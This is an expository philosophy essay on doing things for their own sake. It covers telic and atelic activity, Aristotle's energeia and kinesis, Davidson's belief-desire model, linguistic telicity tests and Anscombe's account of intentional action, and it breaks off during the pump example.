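# Action Done for Its Own Sake and Goal-Directed Models of Agency

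## What is it to do something for its own sake?

A person does something for its own sake when she does it not, or not only, as a means to something further. The phrase is used in ethics and in the philosophy of action, which asks what an action is and how to explain one. Such actions are awkward for most theories of agency, because most are goal-directed models, which explain or predict what an agent does by something it pursues. Many psychologists and philosophers cite a desire for some end and a belief about how to achieve it. Decision theorists cite a utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, cite a reward that the program learns to maximise. These models easily fit a trip to the dentist, but it is harder to say how they fit an evening walk taken for its own sake.

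### Five cases

- A stroll. After supper a woman goes out walking, heading nowhere in particular.
- A talk with a friend. Two old friends sit in a kitchen for an hour and talk about whatever comes up.
- A game of chess. Two people play one evening, with no money or title at stake.
- A kick at a door. A man reads an infuriating letter and kicks the nearest door. He does not want it open and he does not want it broken.
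- A promise to the dead. A daughter promised her father that she would plant a pear tree in his garden. He has since died, nobody else knows of the promise, and she plants the tree.

All of these people act intentionally in the sense that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made standard, which means that it is appropriate to ask them "Why are you doing that?" and to expect a reason, even if they reply "No particular reason".

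People often confuse three questions about acts done for their own sake. The first is whether the act has an end, meaning anything for the sake of which the person does it, whether a result or the activity itself. The second is whether the act has an end-state, meaning a condition of the world, distinct from the doing, that completes the action when it comes about. The third is whether the person acts for a reason.

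The daughter's act has an end-state, which is that the tree is in the ground. The stroll has no end-state, but the woman still has an end, which is to be out strolling. Chess has an end-state and other ends too. According to the account of games printed in the New Statesman (2019), the goal of chess is for the pieces to finish in a checkmate pattern. But the philosopher Bernard Suits (1973) pointed out in *The Elements of Sport* that a long-distance runner can truthfully give three different purposes for entering a race: to take part, to win, and to cross the line ahead of the others. A runner could cross the line first without winning, by cutting across the infield. A chess player could give the same three kinds of answer, and only the checkmate pattern is an end-state that someone could bring about without playing.

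An end can also lie outside the activity even though there is no moment at which it is achieved. In *The good of success is not at the time of success*, Alexander Pruss (2025) imagines someone who strives to ensure that a disease never returns, in a world whose future is infinite. Her goal concerns the world rather than her own activity, but she can never say that she has now succeeded. Health is a somewhat similar end, because achieving it doesn't finish the pursuit of it.

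A person can also act with an end in view without being aware of a reason for the action. Stephen Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* describes Ayesha, who surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She has no doubt about her purpose, but at first she cannot say why a kiss should console him, whether through its softness or through the solidarity it shows. Butterfill holds that reasons explain why she kissed Tom, but that she was not aware of them as reasons. The man at the door is a harder case. Asked why he kicked it, he may say that he was furious, and it is debatable whether fury gave him a reason or an end, or only caused the kick.

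### Telic and atelic, end and means

In *The Midlife Crisis*, Kieran Setiya (2014) borrows two terms from linguistics to distinguish activities that have an end-state from those that don't. A telic activity, such as walking home tonight, writing an essay or buying a house, has a built-in point at which it is finished. An atelic activity has no such point. Someone who goes for a walk with no destination will eventually stop, but she has nothing to complete, and she already has what she wants from the walk at every step. Talking with a friend is also atelic. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, Setiya remarks that nobody could "complete the project of hanging out with your friends". The distinction has roots in Aristotle, who had his own tests for it.

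It is tempting to treat "atelic" as another name for "done for its own sake". The table keeps them apart.

| | For its own sake | As a means |
|---|---|---|
| Telic | Climbing a peak for the climb | Walking home to get supper |
| Atelic | Strolling for the pleasure of strolling | Jogging for health |

Whether an act has an end-state does not settle whether it is done for its own sake. Without a summit to aim at, a climber would just be scrambling about on rocks, yet she does not climb in order to be at the top. Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, note that a mountaineer does without the helicopter because he wants to climb. Setiya gives the example of a scientist who thinks that finding things out matters in itself, whatever the applications. Each of her proofs is over once she has it, but she still values the proving. Other acts have no built-in finish and are not done for their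 own sake. A jogger may dislike every minute of her run, and Setiya mentions people who stroll only to recover energy for some other task.

Of the five cases, only the stroll and the talk belong in the bottom left cell. Chess and the planting of the tree are telic, though the players and the daughter need not be after anything further. The kick is harder to place because it is over almost as soon as it begins. Linguists have counted some momentary acts, such as reaching a summit, as neither telic nor atelic, but Setiya classes them as telic because they aim at completion. That seems reasonable for the kick too, provided that its completion is only the kick itself and not some further state of the door.

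An act's row in the table depends on how one describes it. The same hour at a desk can be described as writing an essay, which is telic, or as doing philosophy, which is atelic. Setiya recommends writing the essay in order to do philosophy, so that a telic act serves an atelic end. One could likewise play chess in order to spend the evening with a friend. An act can also belong in both columns, since a person may jog for her heart and also because she likes it.

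The columns also concern the agent's reasons, not the activity's value. Pruss illustrates this with a rich eccentric who offers someone $10,000 to pursue something valuable in itself. She correctly concludes that friendship qualifies, and pursues it to collect the money. She is then pursuing friendship because it is valuable in itself, but only as a means to the money. Pruss concludes that "because" does not capture what it is to do something *for* a reason, which is a different and rather mysterious relation.

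Another of Pruss's examples suggests that some acts may be done neither for their own sake nor as a means. Alice, who is 60, takes the same walk every morning. In her thirties she decided to smell the flowers for the sake of smelling them and to climb a tree because exercise is good for health. Now she does both from habit and has forgotten which she chose for which reason. Either she still climbs the tree for her health, though nothing now in her conscious mind makes this so, or there is no fact about whether she climbs it as a means. Pruss finds both options hard to accept and does not choose between them.

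### Offering the result without the doing

In cases less strange than Alice's, we can test whether an agent does something for its own sake by asking whether she would miss anything she wanted if she got the result without doing it. In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever result its user would have produced. He did not work out the details, but he objected that all such machines live our lives for us.

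If a bystander arranged the pieces so that the opponent's king was in checkmate while the chess player was hanging up her coat, the end-state would be reached, but she would not have had a game. Suits makes the same point with a dialogue. Smith wants to get from A to C for a concert and cannot see why anyone should forbid him the quick way through B. Jones, who is also travelling from A to C, supports the ban. He has no particular interest in being at C, but wants to get there without going through B, and before Robinson does. Smith would accept a free lift to C at once, but a lift would defeat Jones's purpose.

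In the case of the promise, suppose a neighbour who knows nothing about it plants a pear tree in the father's garden overnight. The garden is just as the father wished, but the daughter has not kept her word. If she is dismayed, she wanted not only a tree in that place but to plant it herself, as she had said she would.

The test can mislead, because people may refuse the offer for other reasons. The daughter, for example, may think that the neighbour plants trees badly. Nozick addressed this problem in his better-known experience machine, which gives its user any experience she likes while she floats in a tank. He stipulated that trustworthy beings supply the machines and that everyone else can have one too, so that distrust or a wish to help others would not explain a refusal. The offer must also include everything the agent hoped to get *out of* the activity. Hurka and Tasioulas describe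 a pure professional golfer who plays only for money. He will refuse a ball already in the hole, since nobody pays him for that, but if he is offered the prize money he will go home.

The result offered may have to include a feeling. If the chess player wanted only the excitement of a close game, then playing was her means to the excitement, and one would have to offer her that excitement along with the arranged board. Nozick thought that for many activities even this would leave something out, since we want the experience of doing them only because we first want to do them. Accepting the offer is no more reliable a sign than refusing it, since a climber who twists her ankle may be glad of the helicopter. And the stroll has hardly any result to offer, apart from side effects such as fresh air. The test is best treated as evidence of what someone wanted, and it works best on acts that have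 an end-state.

### The belief-desire model

The most influential goal-directed model in philosophy is the belief-desire model. Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) is its standard modern statement. It argues that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a "pro attitude", or favourable attitude, towards actions of a certain kind, and she believes that her action is of that kind. Davidson called this pair the primary reason for the action.

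In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but he goes only because he wants a haircut. To mark this difference, Davidson added that the primary reason for an action is its cause. Other philosophers deny this and hold that one explains an action by citing its goal, without any claim about causes, so their theories are also goal-directed.

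Davidson's condition is broad. The agent must favour actions with a certain property and believe that an action *A*, under a description *d*, has that property. Davidson included the description because a man who flips a switch to turn on the light may also alert a prowler without knowing it, and his reason covers only some descriptions of what he did. The property need not be an effect of the action. An agent can favour an action because it leads to a haircut or because it is a stroll. The philosopher Luca Ferrero observes that these favouring attitudes, or pro attitudes, range from an urge to a sense of duty, so the man at the door and the daughter in the garden both seem to qualify.

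Later summaries are often narrower than Davidson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Velleman's version, which he called the standard story of action, in which a desire for an end and a belief in the action *as a means* to it together cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement. A stroll taken for its own sake does not obviously fit that wording, though it does fit Davidson's, at least formally. He allowed that a person may say she acted "for no reason" and mean only that she had no reason beyond wanting to do it. Yet he also wrote that we cannot explain an action just by saying that it appealed to the agent, without saying what about it appealed. Critics of the model question, among other things, whether "she wanted a stroll" meets that requirement.

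### Three strengths of the claim

The statement that agency is goal-directed can mean at least three things:

1. Every action aims at an end-state.
2. Every action has some end, which may be the action itself.
3. An agent's behaviour can be described as if it maximised something.

The answer may differ for each claim. The end-state claim is the boldest, and the stroll and the talk both seem to count against it. Its defender has to say that the woman walks to become refreshed and that the friends talk to settle something. Setiya finds the same assumption in the pessimism of Arthur Schopenhauer, who held that all willing arises from lack. If everything we ultimately want is a state to be reached, then either we have not reached it and lack what we want, or we have reached it and have nothing left to do. Setiya replies that some of what we want is atelic activity, which has no built-in endpoint,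 and that we have what we want while we are engaged in it.

The stroll is consistent with the claim that every action has some end, because strolling can itself be the end. But if any act can be its own end, then saying that an act has an end may rule nothing out, so a defender of the claim should explain what an act without an end would look like. The kick is one candidate. Another is *wuwei*, or "nonaction", in the *Daode Jing*, the Daoist classic. On one reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, *wuwei* is an ideal way of acting that is neither involuntary nor goal-oriented.

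The as-if claim only describes an agent's choices. If we can assign a number to each option so that she always picks the available option with the highest number, then she behaves as if she were maximising that number, whatever she has in mind. A woman who strolls when she could have watched a film fits this description if strolling gets the higher number. But no fixed set of numbers can describe someone whose choices are inconsistent, such as someone who always picks the stroll over the film, the film over a talk, and the talk over the stroll.

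Even when such a description fits someone's behaviour, it settles little about what they are aiming at. Pruss gives another example, of a diner who once asked a bad philosopher how to be rational. He told her to list the possible pleasures and pains of each option, multiply them by their probabilities, add them up and choose the highest total. She spends hours applying this formula to the menu and orders the kale and salmon salad. She does not care about pleasure. Her only end is to act rationally, and she has taken the philosopher's word for how to do it. An observer who modelled her as a pleasure-seeker could predict her order correctly and still be wrong about why she placed it.

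## How can an activity contain its own end?

Setiya replied to Schopenhauer that a person engaged in an atelic activity already has what she wants from it. The idea goes back to book IX, chapter 6 of Aristotle's *Metaphysics* (1048b18–35), which distinguishes *kinesis* ("change" or "motion") from *energeia* ("activity" or "actuality"). A kinesis is a process that moves toward an end and stops when it gets there, whereas an energeia is complete at every moment while it lasts.

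### Seeing a harbour and building a house

Aristotle uses verb tenses to distinguish activities that contain their own end from those that do not. When a woman looks at a harbour, "she sees the harbour" and "she has seen the harbour" are both true from the first moment. But while a man is building a house, "he has built it" is false, and once it is true, he is no longer building it. Aristotle groups thinking, understanding and living well with seeing, and he groups learning and slimming with building.

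The test depends on the Greek perfect tense. In English, "has seen" suggests a finished event, but the Greek form can describe a present condition, which Murphy (2015), in *Aristotle's ΚΙΝΗΣΙΣ-ΕΝΕΡΓΕΙΑ Distinction and the Ends of Human Action*, renders as being "in a state of having seen". The test is therefore whether the person has already attained what the activity is for, not whether some of the activity is in the past. Otherwise building would pass too, since a builder who is halfway through has done some building.

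On Murphy's reading, an energeia contains its *proximate*, or most immediate, end, while the proximate end of a kinesis is separate from it. An activity can therefore contain its own end and still serve as a means to something else, like the jogger's run in the table of telic and atelic acts. A lookout, for example, watches the harbour so that he can warn the town. His seeing is complete at every moment, though he would not keep watch if there were no danger. Aristotle makes a similar point about products in chapter 8 of the same book, where he says that seeing need not produce anything further, whereas building produces a house in addition to the act itself.

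Someone can still fail at an activity that contains its own end. Jansen (2003), in *Planners, Deciders, Performers*, suggests that it makes no sense to *try* to do something that succeeds as soon as one starts. But Ferrero (2022), in *Introduction to Part 7* of a handbook on agency, points out that someone trying to walk may trip over her own feet. "She is walking" implies "she has walked", but "she is trying to walk" implies neither.

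Walking causes another difficulty, because Aristotle lists it with building. His reason seems to be the one he gives in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.4, where he says that a walk goes from one place to another and that the two places give it its form, while seeing needs nothing later to complete its form. That fits Jansen's example of walking from Gloggnitz to Kirchberg, which is over on arrival. It fits a stroll badly, because the stroller does not go out in order to reach the place where she happens to stop. This is still a problem even if a defender of Aristotle points out that every stroll goes from one place to another.

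Scholars also disagree about whether the passage belongs where it stands. One branch of the surviving manuscripts lacks it. Myles Burnyeat, in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, argued that it does not fit the programme of book IX, though he accepted that Aristotle wrote it. *Being as Activity* replies directly that the book needs the passage to connect energeia with being an end. Santiago Chame goes further, arguing that Aristotle's original concept of energeia applied primarily to activities that contain their ends, and not to motions. There is also evidence that ancient readers knew the passage. According to Gonzalez, in *The Ancient Reception of the Distinction Between 'Activity' (Energeia) and 'Motion' (Kinêsis)*, Plotinus attacked it and Iamblichus answered him. The distinction does not depend on this passage, since Aristotle relies on much the same contrast in the *Ethics*.

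### Acting and making

In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.4–5 Aristotle draws a second distinction, between *poiesis* (making) and *praxis* (acting). Making aims at a product distinct from the making, and the knowledge that guides it is a craft, such as pottery or medicine. Acting has no end beyond acting well, and practical wisdom guides it. Besnier (1996) remarks that Aristotle contrasts the two more sharply here than he usually does.

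In a broad sense, a product is an end-state and need not be an object. Jansen counts pushing a car to a new spot as a making, because the car's being there is something new in the world in addition to the pushing.

The distinction between acting and making does not always match the distinction between energeia and kinesis. Someone who repays a debt out of honesty is clearly acting well. But while she is counting out the notes she has not yet repaid it, and once she has repaid it she is no longer repaying it, so by the tense test repayment is a kinesis. Likewise, the daughter who plants the pear tree keeps her word by doing something that is finished only when the tree is in the ground.

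### The brave act that also aims at victory

The philosopher J. L. Ackrill made this difficulty well known in 1978. Suppose a soldier stands firm at a bridge. Aristotle says a brave person chooses brave acts for their own sake. He also says political and military actions aim at something further, and nobody would face death at a bridge if nothing depended on holding it. So the stand seems to be both an end in itself and a means to victory.

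Hirji (2018) explains in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics* why this is more than careless wording. Aristotle holds that happiness (*eudaimonia*, a life that goes well as a whole) consists of activities worth choosing for their own sake, and for most of the *Ethics* he seems to include brave and just activity among them. If the soldier's stand is worth making because it saves the city, it is unclear how it could be part of his own happiness. But if it is worth making because it is part of his happiness, he appears to be using the city's danger as an opportunity for his own excellence.

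Some scholars avoid the puzzle by rejecting one of the two claims behind it. In *Ethics* X.7 Aristotle says that contemplation alone seems to be loved for itself, since nothing comes of it apart from the contemplating, and these scholars conclude that happiness strictly consists only in contemplation. They then have to explain away X.6, where he says that doing fine and good actions is choiceworthy for its own sake. He hedges that remark with "seem", but as Hirji notes, he goes on to argue that happiness consists in virtuous activity rather than mere amusement.

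Terence Irwin and Jennifer Whiting hold that one action can be a praxis (acting) in virtue of some of its properties and a poiesis (making) in virtue of others. Their view has a precedent in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates ranks highest the goods that we welcome both for themselves and for their results. Jansen similarly holds that acting and making can be exercises of the same capacity, which counts as acting insofar as it takes place in the agent and as making insofar as it takes place in the thing she changes. This shows that an action can be both without contradiction. But on Jansen's version every potter making a pot is also performing a praxis, so the account does not explain what is special about a brave act.

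Hirji thinks Irwin and Whiting's view is right but incomplete, and she wants to know why the two values go together. If they merely happened to coincide in brave acts, being good would not be firmly linked to being happy. She finds the answer in *Ethics* II.4, where Aristotle compares virtue with grammar. A beginner can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or by repeating what someone tells him, but he cannot speak *grammatically*, which requires knowledge of his own. Similarly, an unjust official who shares out money fairly to please powerful people does a just action but does not act justly. To act justly, he would have to know what he was doing, choose the action for its own sake, and do so from a settled character.

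Hirji therefore separates the virtuous action from acting virtuously. The action is for the sake of a result, such as the safety of the city, while acting virtuously is the end in itself. She can link the two because a person can act bravely only by doing something that bravery calls for, and the good that action aims at is what makes it brave.

There are two difficulties with this. First, many commentators read II.4 as saying that a beginner's just actions are just only in a loose sense, and if they are right, the distinction collapses. Hirji replies that Aristotle would then have had no reason to bring in grammar, and that Aristotle draws the same distinction again in VI.12. Second, acting virtuously requires choosing *the action* for its own sake, although the action is supposed to be for the sake of something else. Whiting observes that Aristotle defines virtuous actions partly by their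 intended results, which suggests an answer. Pulling a man from a river is a rescue because it aims to save him. Choosing it for itself, as a rescue, is already choosing it for his sake, so caring about the result does not conflict with choosing the act for itself.

This gives "for its own sake" a different sense from the one it has in chess. If the enemy slips away during the night, the soldier gets the result without having to stand firm, and he ought to be delighted. A chess player who found the checkmate already arranged would feel cheated. Aristotle agrees about the soldier, saying that only a murderous man would make enemies of his friends in order to have a battle. Standing firm is worth choosing for itself only when something needs defending. The solution that keeps both halves still works with this condition added, and Hirji's distinction improves on it. The view that the soldier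 values the battle as a chance to exercise his virtue fails, because such a man would be sorry to see the enemy go.

### Walking and walking home

The modern version of the distinction comes from the study of language. According to Manfred Krifka's *The origins of telicity*, the philosopher Zeno Vendler turned Aristotle's discussion into an account of the predicates we use for actions in 1957. Vendler sorted these predicates into four classes.

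| Class | Examples | Does it unfold over time? | Does it have a built-in finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | knowing the way | It lasts, but has no stages | No |
| Activity | walking, pushing a cart | Yes | No |
| Accomplishment | walking home, building a house | Yes | Yes |
| Achievement | reaching the summit | No | It is itself a finish |

Vendler's classes don't match Aristotle's. Aristotle calls understanding an energeia and walking a kinesis, while Vendler calls understanding a state and walking an activity.

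The usual test adds a phrase of time. "She walked for an hour" is normal, and so is "she walked home in an hour", but both sentences become odd if we swap the phrases. "In an hour" measures how long something took to finish, so it needs an end point, while "for an hour" measures how long something went on. The odd sentences can still make sense. A nurse might say that a patient walked in an hour, meaning that he was on his feet an hour after the operation. "She walked home for an hour" could describe someone who spent an hour on the way and never arrived. So the test works only if we specify what the phrase measures.

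Hornsby (2012), in *Actions and Activity*, explains the difference between the classes by comparing doings with stuff. She uses Davidson's example of Sebastian, who strolled through the streets of Bologna at 2 a.m. It can be true that Sebastian was strolling at 2 a.m. no matter when he set out or stopped. Strolling is like beer in that we can say "there is beer in the fridge" without counting the bottles or puddles of it. Strolling is complete at every moment, whereas a *stroll* is one countable event with a beginning and an end, and the whole of it cannot be present at 2 a.m.

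An early attempt by linguists to define the difference exactly used the subinterval property. A predicate has this property if, whenever it is true of a stretch of time, it is also true of every part of that stretch. If a woman walked from 6:00 to 6:30, then she walked from 6:10 to 6:20. But if she walked home from 6:00 to 6:30, she did not walk home from 6:00 to 6:15, because she had not yet arrived.

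Two later definitions, which Krifka made standard, apply to events instead of times. Here, *x* ⊕ *y* means the event made up of *x* and *y*.

- A predicate *P* is cumulative if, whenever *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y*), also *P*(*x* ⊕ *y*).
- A predicate *P* is quantized if, whenever *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y*), *y* is not a proper part of *x*.

"Walk" is cumulative, because Monday's walking and Tuesday's walking together are still walking. It is not quantized, because a bout of walking contains smaller bouts of walking. "Walk home" is not cumulative, because Monday's walk home and Tuesday's walk home make two walks home. It also seems not to be quantized, though one would expect it to be. The first half of Monday's walk, from the library to the church, is not a walk home, but the second half, from the church to her door, seems to be one. To get a quantized predicate, we have to fix the starting point as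 well, because no proper part of a direct walk home *from the library* both starts at the library and ends at her door. The subinterval property avoids this complication, because a predicate lacks it if even one part doesn't satisfy the predicate.

A verb has the subinterval property if, whenever it is true of a period, it is also true of every part of that period. Very short parts are a problem for this property. A waltz goes in threes, and someone who has taken a single step has not yet waltzed, since she might have been starting a foxtrot. So a couple can waltz for ten minutes even though "they waltzed" is false of many of the half-seconds in those ten minutes. Similarly, lifting one foot is not walking. Taken strictly, then, neither "waltz" nor "walk" has the subinterval property. We could require the property to hold only for parts that are long enough, but it is hard to say how long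 that is without saying "long enough to be waltzing". Three steps may be enough for a waltz, but there seems to be no exact number for walking.

Cumulativity avoids the difficulty because it only adds events together and never divides them. For the same reason, it cannot express Aristotle's thought that an activity is complete at every moment. At most, we can say that the stroller is walking at a given instant because that instant falls within a stretch long enough to be walking. This is a weaker completeness than Aristotle claims for seeing, but it is enough for the stroller, who does not have to reach an endpoint to have been strolling.

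### One walk under two descriptions

These definitions all apply to predicates, so the same half-hour in the street, like the hour at the desk, can have both a telic and an atelic description. On Davidson's view of events, both describe the same event. It is therefore a mistake to ask whether the event itself is telic.

So we cannot infer an agent's end from the fact that a telic description is true. Suppose a woman wanders about after supper, paying no attention to where she is going, and finds herself at her own front door. She has walked home, but getting home was not her end. Conversely, suppose a man sets out for home but is called away at the church. He was walking home, and getting home was his end. The telic description "he walked home" gives that end correctly, although it is not true of what he did.

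The descriptions that reveal an agent's end are among those under which she would accept, and could answer, Anscombe's question "Why are you doing that?" What she would count as failure also helps identify her end. Suppose a flood closes the road she is walking along. If she turns back, content with her half-hour walk, she was out for the walk. If she looks for another bridge, she wanted to get home. Many people want both, and for them both descriptions state ends.

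Jansen draws a related distinction between the action's purpose and the agent's. The purpose of singing as such is just to sing, but a singer may be trying to earn money or to court someone. The action's purpose determines when the action counts as complete. The agent's purpose depends on her deliberation, and nobody can discover it by examining the singing.

### Ends that achieving does not use up

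The philosopher Sebastian Rödl calls health an infinite end, because nobody finishes pursuing it by becoming healthy. Someone who cares about her health has reason to cycle today, eat a decent breakfast tomorrow and carry on in the same way. Someone who goes out to buy a loaf has a finite end, because once she has the loaf, she has nothing more to do for that end. Ferrero notes that philosophers also use "infinite" for atelic ends in general, since these too have no endpoint.

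Each step toward a finite end brings the agent nearer to it, as fetching a spanner brings a broken bicycle closer to being mended. Some philosophers influenced by Anscombe deny that this happens with infinite ends such as health. They hold that a particular act *manifests* an infinite end, in the way that keeping a promise manifests fidelity. Michael Thompson argues that fidelity is the same after a thousand faithful acts as it was before, and that no number of them could complete it. On this view, "I'm cycling for my health" means that this ride is a piece of healthy living. They reason that a means closes a gap between the agent and her end, and that the rider has no gap to close if riding is already part of being healthy.

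Most philosophers accept some requirement to take the means to one's ends. If that requirement applies only where there is a gap to close, it does not apply directly to health. A man who wants to be healthy but never leaves the sofa would then have some other fault, but he would not be failing to take the means to his end, which is hard to believe.

Cycling itself also seems to count against the view. A woman recovering from pneumonia might ride for ten minutes. The ride is part of living healthily, and it also strengthens her, so that she can ride for twenty minutes the next week. She appears to manifest her end and advance it in the same act. A defender of the view can reply that she has two ends, fitness, which comes in degrees and to which the ride is an ordinary means, and living healthily, which the ride manifests. This reply is quite good in the case of cycling.

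It works less well when the end is not fully settled at the start. When two people decide to share their lives, this may at first mean little more than giving up other partners. But doing so makes a new kind of trust possible, and because of that trust, sharing their lives comes to include money, illnesses and plans they would once have kept to themselves. Each step is already a way of sharing their lives, and it also brings them closer to sharing them fully. The steps are not means to a separate condition, like fitness.

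Some infinite ends seem to become more definite as people pursue them, and people seem able to come closer to such an end by doing what already manifests it. Ferrero describes friendship this way. He borrows Talbot Brewer's term and calls it a "dialectical" activity, whose point the friends keep clarifying as they pursue it. The defender could instead say that the couple keep swapping one end for another, but then it is hard to see why they think they are getting better at one thing. Or he could say that they had a single, fully definite end all along and were only finding new ways to manifest it, but most couples would say they knew too little at the beginning for that to be true.

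A goal-directed model that fixes a target in advance and measures the remaining distance works for the loaf of bread, and probably for fitness, but not for the couple, even though they have an end and take means to it.

### Finishing what one values

On Setiya's view, Schopenhauer's complaint still applies to someone who cares only about completing telic projects. Worse, the better she works, the sooner she is done. A woman whose life gets its point from writing a book is working steadily to remove that point. She can start another book, but then she does the same thing again. Setiya thinks this explains why people in middle age may feel that something is missing even though their projects have gone well. As with the essay, he advises them to value the atelic side of the work as well.

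Ferrero's example of building a house complicates this advice. A person may value the process of building and succeed at it from the first day, even if she never finishes the house. But what counts as building it still depends on the house she intends. If she stopped aiming at a house altogether, she would only be moving bricks about. So at least some of the atelic value that Setiya recommends is available only to people who also have a telic aim.

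One can also object that the argument misplaces the value of a project by assuming that the good of finishing arrives at the finish and is then over. Pruss denies this. His campaigner against a disease can never say that she has succeeded, but if the disease never returns, her work was successful while she was doing it. Something similar may be true of the author. When she finishes the book, her years of work turn out to have been spent writing a book that got written, and nothing that happens later can change that.

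If this is right, finishing a project does not destroy its value. That answer may not satisfy Setiya, though, because he is also concerned with what the author is to do the morning after she finishes. She can be glad that she wrote a good book, but having written it doesn't give her anything to do.

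## What did Anscombe say about acting with no further end?

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) held that an act can be intentional even if the agent has no particular reason for it. For example, the morning after finishing her book, a writer might wander down to the end of her garden and, if a neighbour asks why, say "No particular reason". Aristotle's distinction would allow her to say that the wandering contains its own end, but she has not claimed even that. Anscombe also held that such acts are possible only because people act for reasons at other times.

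The book consists of 52 short numbered sections. Constantine Sandis points out in *Anscombe's Intentions* that philosophers tend to cite the first edition but use the wording of the second, published in 1963.

### The question "Why?"

In §5 Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) distinguishes this sense, which concerns the agent's reason, from two others, which concern evidence and causes. If someone announces that the cafeteria has chips today, a listener who asks "Why?" may want evidence, and the answer is that the sign said so. If the lights go out, someone who asks "Why?" wants a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man walks out of a lecture, someone who asks "Why?" normally wants his reason, perhaps that he needed coffee.

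Anscombe starts with the replies by which a person rejects the question "Why?" She does not simply define an intentional action as one done for a reason, because explaining what a reason for acting is would be about as hard as explaining what "intentional" means.

- "I didn't know I was doing that" (§6). A man may know that he is sawing a plank and not know that the plank is Smith's. He saws a plank intentionally, but he doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank.
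- "It was involuntary" (§§7–8). Her example is the jerk that a person's body sometimes gives as he falls asleep. He knows that he jerked without having to observe it, much as he knows that his knee is bent without looking. But he has no such knowledge of what caused the jerk.
- A reply that gives only evidence or a cause (§§9 and 16). Someone who says "I'm going to fail this exam" and explains that she has failed all the others is making a prediction. If she explains that she wants to annoy her parents, she is expressing an intention.

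Speaks turns this into a definition, on which a person acts intentionally if she knows without observation both what she is doing and what is causing it. He then objects that a dizzy man may know in this way that he is falling and that dizziness is the cause, though he isn't falling intentionally. This counts against Speaks's formula more than against Anscombe, who says in §16 that knowing the cause in this way is not enough. Speaks also mentions people who deceive themselves about why they act. They are awkward for the formula too, but a self-deceived man still accepts the question, even though he answers it falsely.

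A better counterexample is someone who presses hard to make ten carbon copies at once. He may intentionally make all ten without knowing that they are all coming through until he checks. Speaks reports Setiya's remedy, which is to require only that the man do *something* in the belief that he is doing it, such as pressing hard. Speaks thinks this claim is true but no longer identifies which actions are intentional. Davidson's man at the light switch also does something in the belief that he is doing it, but he doesn't alert the prowler intentionally.

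### Answers that give no end

In §17 Anscombe denies that people reject the question "Why?" when they reply "For no particular reason", "I just thought I would" or "I was just doodling". If someone asks how much money I have in my pocket, "None" is a good answer, and it doesn't show that the question was out of place. The author in her garden likewise accepts the question and answers that there was no reason. The man who jerked as he fell asleep is more like someone who is asked how much money is in his pocket when he has no pockets.

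Singh states the result in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* that acting intentionally is necessary but not sufficient for acting for a reason. If this is right, philosophers who define an intentional action as one done for a reason define it too narrowly.

An act done for no further reason can still include steps taken in order to do it. The philosopher Lucy Campbell gives the example of someone doing a Bob Dylan impression, who may have to sing certain words to do it but may have no further reason for doing the impression. Similarly, someone can tie her shoelaces in order to go for a stroll that she takes for no particular reason.

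In *Intention*, Anscombe does not always classify actions with no further end as intentional. A person asked "Why?" may reply "I don't know why I did it", which she calls a curious intermediary case in §17. The speaker accepts that the question is appropriate but says that it has no answer. Anscombe says she will call such an act voluntary *rather than* intentional once she has distinguished the two. In §49 she applies the same label to "mere physical movements" that a person explains by saying "I was fiddling". But in §§23 and 25 she says that an answer like "I just thought I would" is enough to make an action intentional.

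Narboux (2020), in *Anscombe's Account of Voluntary Action in Intention*, sets out two ways of dealing with this difficulty. Roger Teichmann thinks that an action counts as intentional only if the question gets a substantial answer, one that gives a reason. That directly contradicts §§23 and 25. John Schwenkler takes §49 to mean only that we don't usually *call* fiddling intentional, but this fits badly with the end of §17. Narboux doesn't claim to remove the difficulty, but he points out that §49 covers only mere physical movements, such as idly stroking one's beard, and that in later writings Anscombe followed Thomas Aquinas in denying that these are human actions in the full sense. This seems the best way to limit the difficulty, because going for a stroll is not a mere physical movement and so remains intentional even if beard-stroking is merely voluntary.

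"For no particular reason" doesn't always make sense as an answer to "Why?" Suppose a man hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. If he says he did it for no particular reason, we don't understand him, though his grammar is fine (§18). Anscombe gives no rule for when an act is too elaborate for this answer to make sense. Perhaps it fails here because someone who takes such care is trying to get something right, and the man denies that there is anything to get right.

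### Why every action could not be like this

Anscombe argues in §20 that even if one act can be intentional without any reason, they could not all be. She imagines that people only ever answer "Why are you doing that?" with "I just am". In her view, the special sense of "Why?" that asks for reasons would then not exist, and neither would intentional action. If nobody ever gave a reason, nothing would distinguish that sense from the others, so "no particular reason" would not report the lack of anything.

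Passing in a card game is similar. A player can pass because people play cards on other turns. If nobody could ever do anything but pass, there would be no game, and saying "pass" would not be a move.

The argument shows that people must sometimes give reasons, but it doesn't show how often, or that the author must have had a hidden reason for going down the garden. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the argument with Davidson's argument that a person can be wrong about particular things but not about most things. Anscombe concludes in §21 that an action can be intentional without an end in view, although we would have no concept of intentional action if people never acted with one.

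In §21 she also rejects the opposite extreme, that everything people do is for the sake of one final end. Some ancient and medieval philosophers argued for this on the grounds that a chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. But the chains need not all stop in the same place, just as roads that all end somewhere need not end in the same town.

### The man at the pump

The best-known example in the book shows what such a chain looks like (§§23–26). A man is pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone else has poisoned the source. The people in the house are leaders of a murderous government, and the man at the pump knows both facts. Several descriptions are true of him:

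1. He is moving his arm up and down.
2. He is operating the pump.
3. He is replenishing the water supply.
4. He is poisoning the inhabitants.

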